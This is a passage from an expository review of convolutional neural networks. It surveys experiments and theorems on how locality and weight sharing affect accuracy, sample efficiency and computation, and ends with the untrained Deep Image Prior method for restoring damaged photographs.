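According to a published theoretical estimate of the time, a network would need about ten training examples per weight to get its error below 10%, which for the largest networks meant over a million digits. Martin and Pittman found that about 5,000 were enough. They suggested that the estimate was too pessimistic because it allowed for every function a network might have to learn, including ones much stranger than those for reading handwriting. They advised anyone building a digit reader to spend limited resources on collecting more examples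 rather than on trying out architectures.

The tie is limited evidence about architecture. A person who sorted the same test digits got 3.4% wrong, because the program that cut the digits out of the checks had made mistakes. The best networks got 4% wrong, so a better architecture could have done only slightly better. Martin and Pittman also scaled every digit to fit its frame and chose the task partly because it didn't require tolerance to shifts, which made up most of LeCun's test.

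The two results are compatible if structure mainly reduces the amount of training data a network needs. LeCun's networks differed a lot in accuracy when trained on 32 images per digit, while the differences nearly disappeared when Martin and Pittman used up to about 3,500 per digit. Neither experiment suggests that locality or weight sharing is necessary for reading digits. But digits are an easy case, and fully connected networks have much more trouble with photographs.

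Martin and Pittman did find other benefits in weight sharing. Having fewer distinct filters made it easier to see what the network had learned, and the filters resembled the line and edge detectors that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex.

### Shuffling the pixels

Two architectures are hard to compare without also changing something else, such as the number of units or layers. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the network the same and scrambling the images. They apply one random rearrangement of the pixel positions to every image in the training and test sets. The scrambled images look like static to a person, but they contain all the original information, because anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it.

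The shuffle makes no difference to a fully connected network, which learns equally well from pixels in any fixed order, but it seriously harms a convolutional network. For example, we can rearrange the eight columns of the three edge images from the first section in the order 5, 1, 7, 3, 8, 2, 6, 4. We then apply the same filter, with rows of −1, 0 and 1, and again replace negative totals with zero.

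| Original row | Feature map | Shuffled row | Feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 3 3 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 3 0 0 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 3 3 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 3 3 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The response moves with the edge in the original images, but shrinks and then disappears in the shuffled ones. The layer is still equivariant, but only to shifts of the shuffled image, which no longer correspond to anything moving in the scene.

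Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the test on three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks (CIFAR-10). The convolutional network was a version of VGG16, a well-known design. The fully connected network consisted of only the last few layers of the convolutional one.

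| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On the original images, the convolutional network led by less than one point for digits and by almost 30 points for photographs. This helps explain why Martin and Pittman saw so little difference with digits. On the shuffled images, the convolutional network was slightly behind in all three cases.

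The shuffled results also show that having few weights is not enough to explain the convolutional network's lead. The network had the same number of weights, shared in the same way, when it scored 57.3% on shuffled images as when it scored 88.9% on unshuffled ones. The constraints have to match some regularity in the images, in this case that nearby pixels are related.

Even 57.3% is far better than the 10% that guessing would give. Shuffling keeps a photograph's overall colours, and it moves the pixel at a given position to the same place in every photograph. Ivan found that the convolutional network made similar mistakes with and without shuffling. In both cases it was best at ships and automobiles, and it often confused cats with dogs.

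Milder scrambling also lowered accuracy. When Ivan cut the photographs into a four-by-four grid and rearranged the tiles, leaving each one intact, accuracy fell considerably. The network had evidently been using patterns larger than the tiles, which were eight pixels across. In another test, Ivan swapped pixels only with others nearby, and accuracy dropped quickly as the swapping distance grew.

Ivan also tried spreading out the filters so that each covered widely separated pixels, and reached 62% on the shuffled photographs. He took this to mean that spread-out filters capture some of the long-range relationships that shuffling creates. That seems doubtful, because after a completely random shuffle, sixteen pixels that are far apart are no more likely to be related than sixteen that are side by side. Ivan had also replaced the whole stack of convolutional layers with two, which may explain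 the gain.

*Position* (2025), a paper about formulas meant to predict how well networks do on new data, includes a recent version of the test. It used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and 10,000 MNIST digits. Depending on the training method, the network got 1.4% to 2.5% of new digits wrong with the original images, and 4.1% to 6.0% when the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. When each image had its own random shuffle, which preserves only the number of pixels of each brightness, the error rose to about 45%. That is still much better than guessing, perhaps because an 8 takes more ink than a 1.

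Besides accuracy, shuffling affects closure, the tendency to see an incomplete outline as a whole shape. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), Inception, a convolutional network, showed closure after training on ordinary photographs but not after training on shuffled ones. The architecture was the same both times, so it doesn't produce closure by itself. Closure requires both local filters and images in which neighbouring pixels are related.

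### Separating locality from weight sharing

Shuffling the pixels removes the benefits of locality and weight sharing together. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) measured their effects separately. He began with two convolutional networks, a deep one with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with one, each followed by two fully connected layers. He then made a locally connected and a fully connected version of each. None of the networks used pooling, which would have made the effect of convolution harder to isolate.

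The table shows accuracy on new images after 4,000 passes through the training set. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 89.8% | 62.3% | 95.9% |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.1% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.6% | 35.5% | 91.0% |
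| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

Locality matters most in every comparison. For the deep networks on CIFAR-10, locality adds more than 22 points, while weight sharing adds less than four. On the house numbers, weight sharing adds nothing.

In LeCun's comparison, by contrast, almost all the improvement came from weight sharing. A likely reason is that he had only 320 training images, which makes it valuable for a network to apply what it learns at one position to all the others. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so a separate filter at each position gets plenty of examples of its own. LeCun's shifted drawings would also have added to the difference.

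The 22-point figure is probably too high an estimate of the value of locality, because the deep fully connected network used for comparison does 15 points worse than the shallow one, even though both have the same number of weights. In the shallow networks, locality adds about seven points on CIFAR-10, which is still six times as much as weight sharing adds.

Longer training made up for some of the missing structure in the shallow fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, it was 11.4 points behind its convolutional counterpart after 400 passes and 8.4 points behind after 4,000. The deep fully connected network got slightly worse with longer training.

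Neyshabur also measured how large each kind of network had to be to fit the training photographs to a set level. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, needed the fewest weights, followed by the deep convolutional network, the shallow one and the fully connected network. When he made all four very large, with around a billion weights each, their accuracy on new photographs followed the same order. The smallest size at which an architecture can fit the training photographs is therefore a much better guide to its accuracy on new ones than the network's actual size.

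### Can a fully connected network find the same solution?

Since convolutional networks are a special case of fully connected ones, a good fully connected solution always exists, but training may not find it.

For a long time, it looked as though training would not bring fully connected networks up to the level of convolutional ones. The abstract of "Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?", a 2017 paper by Urban and colleagues, begins "Yes, they do." According to Neyshabur, their best fully connected network reached 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though they had trained it to imitate a better network. Before his own work, the best result he knew of for a fully connected network was 78.6%, which took pre-training and many altered copies of the training images.

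d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, tried giving the fully connected network a better starting point. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes, saving copies along the way, and it reached about 72%. They then rewrote each copy as a fully connected network. Right after this conversion, the new network gave the same answer as the old one for every image, but all its weights were now free to change, including those that had been zero. They trained each converted network for another 100 passes.

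An ordinary fully connected network of the same shape, trained from the usual random start, reached at most about 57.5%. The converted networks all did better, by an amount that depended on when they were converted. Those converted after about 20 passes equalled or slightly beat the fully trained convolutional network. Those converted near the end stayed at about its level, since they had little left to learn.

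The converted networks stayed close to their convolutional form even though nothing now held them to it. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the size of the weights that linked units to pixels outside their original patches, as a share of the size of all the weights. This share never exceeded 8% in the converted networks, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The filters at different positions also remained nearly identical.

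The new long-range weights were useless by themselves, but they improved the result when combined with the local ones. Some of the new weights came to look like rough silhouettes of objects. The network seems to have added crude template matching to the features it had already learned.

So convolution doesn't have to constrain the network throughout training. In this experiment it helped most early on, by leading the network to a region of good solutions that ordinary training misses. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same general pattern with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, and with a different training method on CIFAR-10.

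They also converted the convolutional network before training it, while its filters were still random. The resulting network reached about 62.5%, five points more than the ordinary one. They concluded that even an untrained convolutional pattern is a good starting point. That may be right, but the two networks differed in more than the pattern. The converted one began with nearly all its weights at zero and the rest at a scale suited to small patches. A network with the same number of nonzero weights placed at random would have shown how much of the gain came from the convolutional arrangement itself.

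In these experiments, people had still supplied the convolutional structure. Neyshabur tested whether a network could learn it from the images. He trained the shallow fully connected network with a penalty on the size of its weights and a rule that set small weights to exactly zero. This method, β-LASSO, favours networks with few connections and uses no information about which pixels are neighbours.

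The connections that survived were mostly local. The network also learned to skip some pixels within a neighbourhood, which let it cover a wider area with the same number of weights. It had fewer weights than the locally connected network Neyshabur had built by hand. Its accuracy was 85.2% on CIFAR-10, 59.6% on CIFAR-100 and 94.1% on SVHN, about what convolutional networks achieved in 2013.

β-LASSO ignores the order of the pixels, so it would do just as well on shuffled photographs, where Ivan's convolutional network reached only 57.3% accuracy. Neyshabur's own deep convolutional network was still more accurate than β-LASSO on ordinary photographs, at 89.8%.

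This is good evidence that locality reflects a real property of photographs and is more than a convenience for engineers, because the method produced it without being given any information about which pixels are neighbours. But a preference for few connections is still an inductive bias, though a much more general one. Neyshabur also started from a network whose overall shape came from a convolutional network, with a very wide first layer, and this shape alone added about three and a half points compared with a more conventional one with the same number of weights. The penalty also does not encourage a network to use the same weights in different places, so the experiment does not show whether weight sharing could develop in the same way.

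### Millions of images

If a network's structure makes up for limited training data, its advantage should shrink as the dataset grows. CIFAR-10 is too small to test this properly. By 2020, large companies could train on hundreds of millions of images, and Google researchers used a dataset of that size to test the vision transformer.

The transformer turns each patch of an image, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch takes in information from all the others, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. A patch can use information from the opposite corner of the picture as easily as from the patch beside it. The network has to learn which patches are next to each other.

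Vision transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet, the collection of roughly 1.3 million images used to train AlexNet. They did better when trained on about 300 million images. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that, in general, a network needs less inductive bias when it has more data. According to the review, transformers do very well on images but need a lot of them, while convolutional networks perform well with fewer.

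Vision transformers have some spatial structure. Each patch is a small neighbourhood, and the network processes all the patches with the same weights, so the first step is much like a convolution with a large filter that moves a whole patch at a time. Neyshabur mentions earlier work in which related transformers learned local patterns on their own when their input included each pixel's position. The success of transformers therefore shows that a network can work well with much less built-in structure than a convolutional network has, but it doesn't show that a network can work well without any built-in structure.

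Fully connected networks are a stricter test. In 2023 Gregor Bachmann and colleagues trained large ones on millions of labelled images and then adapted them to smaller collections. On CIFAR-10, the networks classified well over 90% of images correctly, compared with 59.3% for the fully connected network in Ivan's experiment, which was trained only on CIFAR-10. So a network doesn't need locality or weight sharing to classify small photographs accurately.

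Bachmann's networks needed far more images than a convolutional network to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they were still much less accurate on ImageNet. Their training also included randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, as AlexNet's had, which taught them by example some of what weight sharing would have built in. Mathematicians have proved that convolutional networks need fewer examples for some simplified problems, which fits these results.

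### What the structure saves in computation

Suppose a layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, and produces an output for each filter at every position. It has 65,536 output units, and each one receives 27 numbers, nine from each of the three colour channels.

| Type of layer | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1,728 | 1.8 million |
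| Locally connected | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Fully connected | 201 million | 201 million |

The saving in multiplications comes entirely from locality. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights the computer has to store and learn, but the computer still has to multiply at every position. Among LeCun's five small networks, for example, Net-5 has the fewest weights but the most connections, so it needs the most multiplications to classify a digit.

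Neyshabur notes that the number of weights in the fully connected versions of his networks grows with the fourth power of the image's width. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, the fully connected layer in the table would need about 480 billion weights, while the convolutional layer would still need 1,728. A designer can use fewer units in the fully connected layer, but with too few, the network can't represent what the convolutional one does.

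This limit affected even the experiments. Neyshabur had to design new convolutional networks because the fully connected versions of existing ones were too large to train. d'Ascoli and colleagues used a simple network for most of their work for the same reason, and they describe their conversion method as highly impractical despite its gains in accuracy. Hardly anyone has the resources to build the equivalent fully connected network for full-size photographs.

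Vision transformers largely avoid this problem, because they handle a few hundred patches instead of tens of thousands of pixels and use the same weights for every patch. But they are hard to compare with convolutional networks. When a transformer does better after training on a huge collection of images, the reason may be its architecture or the extra computation used to train it.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks of an existing design on about four billion labelled images. The networks did about as well on ImageNet as vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. This result makes it hard to argue that convolutional structure becomes a handicap once there is enough data. It also gives no sign that the structure still saved much computation compared with a transformer, which has some of the same efficiencies.

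Both transformers and convolutional networks were still in use in 2025. In August of that year, Meta released DINOv3, a family of general-purpose vision networks whose largest model is a transformer with about seven billion weights. Meta also trained several much smaller convolutional networks to imitate that transformer, for users with less computing power.

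## What mathematical analysis says about locality and weight sharing

Experiments on photographs leave some doubt about what causes a difference in accuracy, because nobody knows exactly which regularities the photographs contain. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by inventing a task whose regularities they choose, then proving how many examples each kind of network needs to learn it. They can add locality to a network first and weight sharing second, and their results hold for images of every size. But the tasks must be much simpler than recognising a cat.

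These analyses usually calculate the sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples that brings a learning method's error on new examples below a chosen level. Most results give only its rate of growth. If a network needs "order d²" examples for images with d pixels, doubling the pixels roughly quadruples the examples needed, but the actual number could be 2d² or 200d².

Several of the results below use a teacher–student set-up. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those inputs and labels. Because the researchers know the teacher's weights, they can measure exactly how much the student still differs from the teacher.

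### Why fully connected networks need more examples

A wide enough fully connected network can copy any convolutional one, as in the conversion by d'Ascoli and colleagues. A proof that convolutional networks have an advantage therefore has to show that a fully connected network won't learn the task through ordinary training without many examples. This is hard because nobody can follow the training of a large network in mathematical detail. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, got around this with an argument from symmetry.

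An image with d pixels is a point in a space with d dimensions. Ivan's shuffling experiment swapped the axes of that space. A rotation is more drastic because it replaces every pixel value with a mixture of all the old ones, though it keeps the distances between images the same. If someone applies the same rotation to all the training and test images, a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent will, on average, do exactly as well as before. Its first layer only multiplies pixels by weights and adds, so rotating the weights along with the images gives the same sums. The random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated start is as likely as the original one, and every training step keeps the weights rotated in the same way as the images.

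Because of this symmetry under rotation, the network needs more training examples. Li and colleagues illustrate this with images in which every pixel is 0 except one, which is either 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. The symmetry means that the network's output for a new image can depend only on how much the image overlaps with each training image. If the new image's nonzero pixel was 0 in every training image, there is no overlap, and the network can only guess. With 1,000 pixels and 400 training images, at least 600 pixels were 0 in every training image, so the network gets at least 30% of new images wrong. By contrast, a network that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results can learn the task from a single image.

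Their main theorem concerns a list of 2d random numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The label indicates whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network needs order d² examples to learn this, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number, however large d is. The difference again comes from the symmetry, because a method unaffected by rotation must be able to learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Telling these versions apart takes order d² bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit.

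Li and colleagues also tried a version of the task on small colour images, where the label is whichever of two colour channels has the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with 10 filters per layer consistently outperformed fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer, on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The theorem doesn't cover every training method. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rotating the images changes how it behaves, though shuffling their pixels does not. For methods like this, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap, using black images with two white pixels that are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. A fully connected network needs at least one example for every ten pixels to get its error down to 25%, or 1,000 examples for a row of 10,000 pixels. Nine examples are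 enough to give a convolutional network a 99% chance of making no mistakes.

A penalty on the absolute values of the weights also breaks the rotation symmetry. Neyshabur's β-LASSO uses such a penalty, which helps explain how it learns local connections that ordinary training does not.

### Separating locality from weight sharing

The theorems about rotation compare networks with both locality and weight sharing to networks with neither. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) studied the two constraints separately in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*.

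The analysis starts from a general problem called the curse of dimensionality. To learn an arbitrary function of d numbers, a method needs examples close to every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d. The error then falls only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. That is 512 times as many for nine pixels, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many for a thousand pixels, which is more than anyone could collect.

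In their model, the teacher's output is a sum of contributions from small patches, each t pixels wide. The student has filters s pixels wide. As long as s is at least as large as t, the error falls as

error ∝ n^(−β), with β = α / s

where α measures how smooth the teacher's function is. The number of pixels in the whole image does not appear. For a fairly rough function with α = 1, a student with filters three pixels wide needs 2³ = 8 times as many examples to halve its error, whether the image has nine pixels or nine thousand. If its filters cover the whole image, which makes it a fully connected network, the curse returns.

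Weight sharing does not appear in the formula for β either. If a student has separate filters at each patch, its error falls at the same rate, but it needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches, because it has to learn the same thing again in each place. Favero and colleagues therefore conclude that locality is what overcomes the curse of dimensionality and is the main source of a convolutional network's performance.

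The first half of that conclusion follows from the model, but the second depends on how much data someone has. A 3-by-3 filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 900 positions, and needing 900 times as many examples would rule out most real projects, even if the error eventually fell at the same rate. However, Neyshabur's deep network without weight sharing was less than four points behind on CIFAR-10, so for photographs, a network without sharing probably needs far less extra data than that.

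The formula rests on strong assumptions. It describes extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, whose weights barely change during training, so the networks combine random features instead of learning new ones. Part of the derivation uses methods from statistical physics that lack a full proof. Still, simulations closely matched the prediction, even with only a few hundred examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, the error also fell faster with smaller filters.

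In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) wanted a task more like finding an object in a photograph. They object that the main task of Li and colleagues is hard because of how two halves of the input interact, whereas the label of a photograph usually depends on something small that can appear anywhere.

Lahoti and colleagues study images that consist of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and random noise covers the whole image. The network must identify which of the two versions is present. They prove that a convolutional network can learn this from order k + d examples (ignoring logarithms), while a locally connected network needs at least order kd and a fully connected one at least order k²d. These formulas leave out constant factors and the amount of noise, so the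 following values, for patches of 25 numbers, show only how the requirements grow.

| Patches (k) | Convolutional, k + d | Locally connected, kd | Fully connected, k²d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 125 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 25,000 | 25,000,000 |

The proof shows that a network without weight sharing needs k times as many examples, because it has to learn the pattern separately for each patch and only one example in k has the pattern in any given patch. A fully connected network also has no patches built into its structure. For each location, it has to find the pattern among all kd numbers in the image instead of the d numbers in one patch, which multiplies the number of examples needed by k again.

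In this proof, the advantage of weight sharing grows with the number of patches, but only up to a limit. In the table, the locally connected network needs about 7, 20 and then 24 times as many examples as the convolutional one, and the ratio can never exceed 25, the size of a patch. The limit comes from the k in k + d. Lahoti and colleagues attribute that term to their way of analysing gradient descent, though training this way may really require the extra examples.

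The convolutional network in the proof learns in two steps. The first step aligns its filter slightly with the pattern. Because the network's units ignore weak responses, most patches of pure noise have no effect in the second step, and the filter can learn from the remaining patches. These units suit this task particularly well, but most image networks don't have them.

### Following the training exactly

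The theorems so far bound the number of examples needed or describe the error after a great many examples, but they don't follow the networks through training. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) follows training in a teacher–student model simple enough to solve.

The input has P positions arranged in a ring (P now counts positions, not training examples), and each position holds D random numbers, called features. This resembles the deeper layers of a convolutional network, which have few positions but many feature maps. The teacher has one filter, which covers a few neighbouring positions. It applies the filter at all P positions, passes each result through an S-shaped function and adds up the outputs. The label is this sum, sometimes with random noise added.

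The convolutional student has one shared filter, and the locally connected student has P separate ones. Each training step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. When D is very large, random fluctuations average out, and a few summary numbers, such as the overlap between the student's filter and the teacher's, follow exact equations. Simulations with D = 1,000 already matched the equations well.

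With P = 4, the convolutional student calculates a correction at each of the four positions after each example and applies all four to the same filter. The locally connected student also calculates four corrections, but applies each to a different filter. If the positions are uncorrelated, meaning that the numbers at one position don't help predict those at another, the shared filter moves on average four times as far towards the teacher's filter as each separate filter does.

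Each correction also contains some random error. When D is large, inputs at uncorrelated positions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the square of the four errors' combined size is only four times that of one error. It would be sixteen times as large if the errors pointed in the same direction. Progress and noise therefore increase by the same factor, which preserves the ratio. If both students start from equivalent weights and use the same step size, the locally connected student has the same error after 4,000 examples as the convolutional one after 1,000, and the same error after 20,000 as the convolutional one after 5,000. For P positions, the factor is exactly P throughout training.

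Mori and Weber then gave the convolutional student a filter wider than the teacher's. The student then needs order D log D examples, compared with order D when the filters have equal width. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can reproduce the teacher in three ways, by putting the teacher's weights in its left, middle or right slot and zeros in the others. Random starting weights hardly favour any of these, so the student settles into a compromise between them and its error stops falling for a while. A tiny imbalance between left and right then grows exponentially until one side dominates, and the error drops suddenly. The imbalance starts out smaller when D is larger, so it needs more examples to grow, which adds the factor of log D. This result comes from solving the equations numerically and isn't a proof.

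This penalty is much milder than the one Favero and colleagues found. In their model, wider filters permanently reduce the rate at which the error falls. A likely reason is that their student can't change its features, so it never learns to ignore the extra pixels, whereas the student in the newer model can set the extra weights to zero. The benefit of building in exactly the right degree of locality may therefore depend on how much a network can adapt its filters during training.

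### When neighbouring positions are alike

In photographs, neighbouring positions are correlated. Mori and Weber model this by giving every pair of positions the same correlation c, between 0 and 1. The exact P-fold advantage then disappears, and weight sharing can even do harm.

A shared filter that is slightly wrong makes similar mistakes on similar inputs, and these accumulate when the student adds up its outputs. Separate filters are wrong in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel. For four positions with c = 0.5 and a teacher whose weights are about as large as the students' starting weights, the formulas give a starting error of about 6.5 for the convolutional student and 4.6 for the locally connected one. Mistakes also accumulate in this way at the end of training if the labels are noisy. A student that keeps taking steps of the same small size then never settles completely,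 and the convolutional student's remaining error is about 2.3 times that of the locally connected one.

Those figures assume both students use the same step size. When Mori and Weber instead chose the best constant step size for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better in short runs and the convolutional student in long ones. The shared filter approaches the teacher's faster, so it can use smaller steps, which leave less error at the end. With four positions, filters that cover one position, c = 0.5 and noisy labels, their approximate formula gives a changeover at roughly 2D examples, or 2,000 when D is 1,000.

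Correlation between positions may be one reason why weight sharing added so little in Neyshabur's experiments, but the comparison is loose. He trained his networks on the same photographs thousands of times, while the student networks in the model train on each example only once. The correlation in photographs also fades with distance, whereas the model makes it equal for every pair of positions. The equations can handle correlation that fades, but Mori and Weber leave that case for later work.

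### Local filters that nobody built in

All these results measure what a network gains from having the structure built in. A fully connected network might develop the structure by itself if the images make local filters useful enough. In the experiments described earlier, this happened only with help, such as training with β-LASSO, which favors few connections.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that ordinary training can lead units in a fully connected network to respond to only a small region of an image. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two classes of artificial images. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and made of irregular light and dark blotches with fairly sharp edges, and brightness varied over shorter distances in one class than in the other. The network classified more than 98% of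 the images correctly. About half of its hidden units ended up with weights close to zero everywhere except in one small region, while the other half developed wave-like patterns that covered the whole image.

In similar experiments, the local filters spread out to cover the input. They had nearly the same shape and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The network had thus developed something like weight sharing as well as locality, although nothing forced any two units to have the same weights.

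To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set of images from a Gaussian distribution. Every pair of pixels had the same correlation as before, but the images looked blurry because they had no sharp edges. The network was almost as accurate on these images but developed no local filters, so correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to produce local filters. Edges involve relationships among larger groups of pixels. In a simplified network with one unit, relationships among four pixels at a time made the filter local.

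Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out more precisely which images have this effect. For a single unit, the distribution of brightness at each pixel matters most. If the values cluster near two extremes, as in a mostly black and white picture, weights that are already large in some neighbourhood grow faster than the rest, and the filter becomes concentrated in one small region. If most values are close to the average with a few extreme exceptions, the unit develops a wave-like pattern instead. In 26 of 28 trials with black-and-white inputs, their equations correctly predicted exactly where the filter would form.

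They also identified a family of distributions, called elliptical, that can be very far from Gaussian and still never produce local filters. A sharp departure from a Gaussian is therefore not enough. The filters in their model are local, but unlike many filters in trained image networks and many cells in the visual cortex, they don't respond to edges at a particular angle.

These results weaken the claim that people must build in locality and weight sharing, because both can arise from training when the images have the right statistics. There are still reasons to build them in, however. In one experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 images per pixel, or 40 million images of only 20 by 20 pixels. They also point out that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure when trained on ordinary image classification.

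Like the local connections that β-LASSO found, these filters support one part of the structural explanation, namely that building in locality gives the network something it would otherwise have to discover with great difficulty.

### What the models leave out

The random inputs in these models are much simpler than photographs, which may exaggerate the difficulty for fully connected networks. In the main task of Li and colleagues, the inputs have the same statistics after any rotation, so they contain no hint of which numbers belong together, as the edges in a photograph do. Still, the gap remained when Li and colleagues applied their artificial labels to real photographs, so random inputs aren't its only cause.

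The convolutional networks in all the main proofs are also shallow, with a single hidden layer, although the lower bound of Li and colleagues covers fully connected networks of any depth. Mori and Weber's student networks have only one filter per position. Objects in photographs have parts that are made of smaller parts, and a deep network can combine simple features into complex ones in a way that these models can't represent. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), extends the earlier analysis to deep convolutional networks, again in the limit of extreme width. These networks can adapt to the spatial scale of the function they are learning, unlike the shallow ones.

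A more basic limit is that the researchers chose tasks that convolutional networks can solve. In the teacher–student models, the teacher is usually convolutional itself, so the function to be learned has exactly the structure built into the convolutional student. The theorems show how many examples this structure saves when it fits the task, but we need experiments to find out how well it fits photographs. In the model of Favero and colleagues, one kind of poor fit is a student whose filters are narrower than the teacher's patches. This student can't represent the teacher's function, so its error stays above a fixed level no matter how many examples it is trained on.

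## What convolutional networks can do before any training

Researchers can test how well locality and weight sharing suit real photographs by using a convolutional network without training images. Anything the network can still do with a photograph must come from its architecture, the photograph itself, or the choices people made when setting up the network.

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) applied this test to image restoration, which includes removing noise, enlarging small pictures and filling in missing parts. The best methods at the time were convolutional networks trained on large collections of pictures, so it was natural to assume that their performance came from the training. The "prior" in the title is an inductive bias towards certain kinds of picture.

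### One network for one picture

The network in this method turns an array of random numbers, z, into a picture, whereas a recogniser turns a picture into a label. The array holds 32 grids, each the size of the picture, and normally stays fixed. The network's convolutional layers first shrink its feature maps and then enlarge them. Its weights, of which there are about two million, start at random values.

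The program then runs the usual training cycle a couple of thousand times, with the difference between the network's output and the damaged photograph as the loss. In symbols, it looks for

θ* = argmin over θ of ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, f_θ(z) is the picture the network produces with those weights, x₀ is the damaged photograph, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The restored picture is f_θ*(z).

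A perfect copy of the damaged photograph would satisfy the formula best, and the network would eventually produce one, noise included. The method works because the network produces a much cleaner picture before that. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a picture spoiled by JPEG compression, the blocks and halos were gone after 2,400 steps but were back after 50,000. To remove noise, they stopped after 1,800 steps.

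Other jobs need only a different comparison. To enlarge a picture, the program shrinks the network's output to the size of the small original before comparing the two. To fill in missing parts, it compares only the known pixels. Countless pictures would pass either comparison equally well. If the program adjusted the missing pixels directly, they would keep their starting values, because the comparison doesn't depend on them. But the network's filters apply everywhere in the picture, so a change that improves the known pixels also changes the missing ones.

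"Untrained" here means that the network learns from no photograph other than the one it is working on. Its weights still change thousands of times, and by the end they fit that photograph closely. For the next picture it starts again from random weights, which in 2017 meant several minutes on a graphics processor. The method also relies on some outside knowledge, because people chose the network's depth, the step size and the stopping point after seeing what worked. In one of the examples with a large hole, a different step size gave a visibly worse result.

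### Scores beside other methods

Researchers usually score restored pictures by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, PSNR equals 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared error per pixel. An extra 3 decibels means about half the squared error, and an extra 10 means a tenth.

| Task | Deep image prior | Other methods without a training set | Trained network |
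|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise, 9 colour pictures | 29.22 to 31.00 | 30.26 (non-local means), 31.42 (BM3D) | no score given |
| Enlarging four times, Set5 | 29.90 | 28.43 (bicubic) | 32.10 (SRResNet) |
| Enlarging four times, Set14 | 27.00 | 26.05 (bicubic) | 28.53 (SRResNet) |
| Filling in half the pixels, 11 pictures | 33.48 | 31.19 (sparse coding) | no score given |

For noise removal, a single run scored 29.22. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised this to 30.43, and averaging two runs raised it to 31.00. This is slightly below the score of BM3D, a hand-designed program from 2007 that finds similar patches in different parts of a picture and cleans them up together.

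The deep image prior did better at filling in scattered missing pixels. It beat the sparse coding method, which builds each picture from a small stock of local patterns, by 0.3 to 6.5 decibels on all 11 pictures.

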